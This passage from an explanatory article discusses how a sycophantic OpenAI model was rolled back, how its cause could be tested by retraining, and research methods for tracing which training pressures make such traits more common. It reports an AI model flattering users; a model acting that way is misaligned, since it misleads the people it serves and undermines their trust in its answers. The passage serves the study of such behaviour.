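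OpenAI also worked out its explanation afterwards, within a week of the rollback. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the new feedback signal and check whether the sycophancy disappears.

Researchers are developing ways to measure such causes during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. The covariance calculation that Soubki and colleagues tested is another. If OpenAI had scored sycophancy at each stage of training, it could have seen the trait rising before release.
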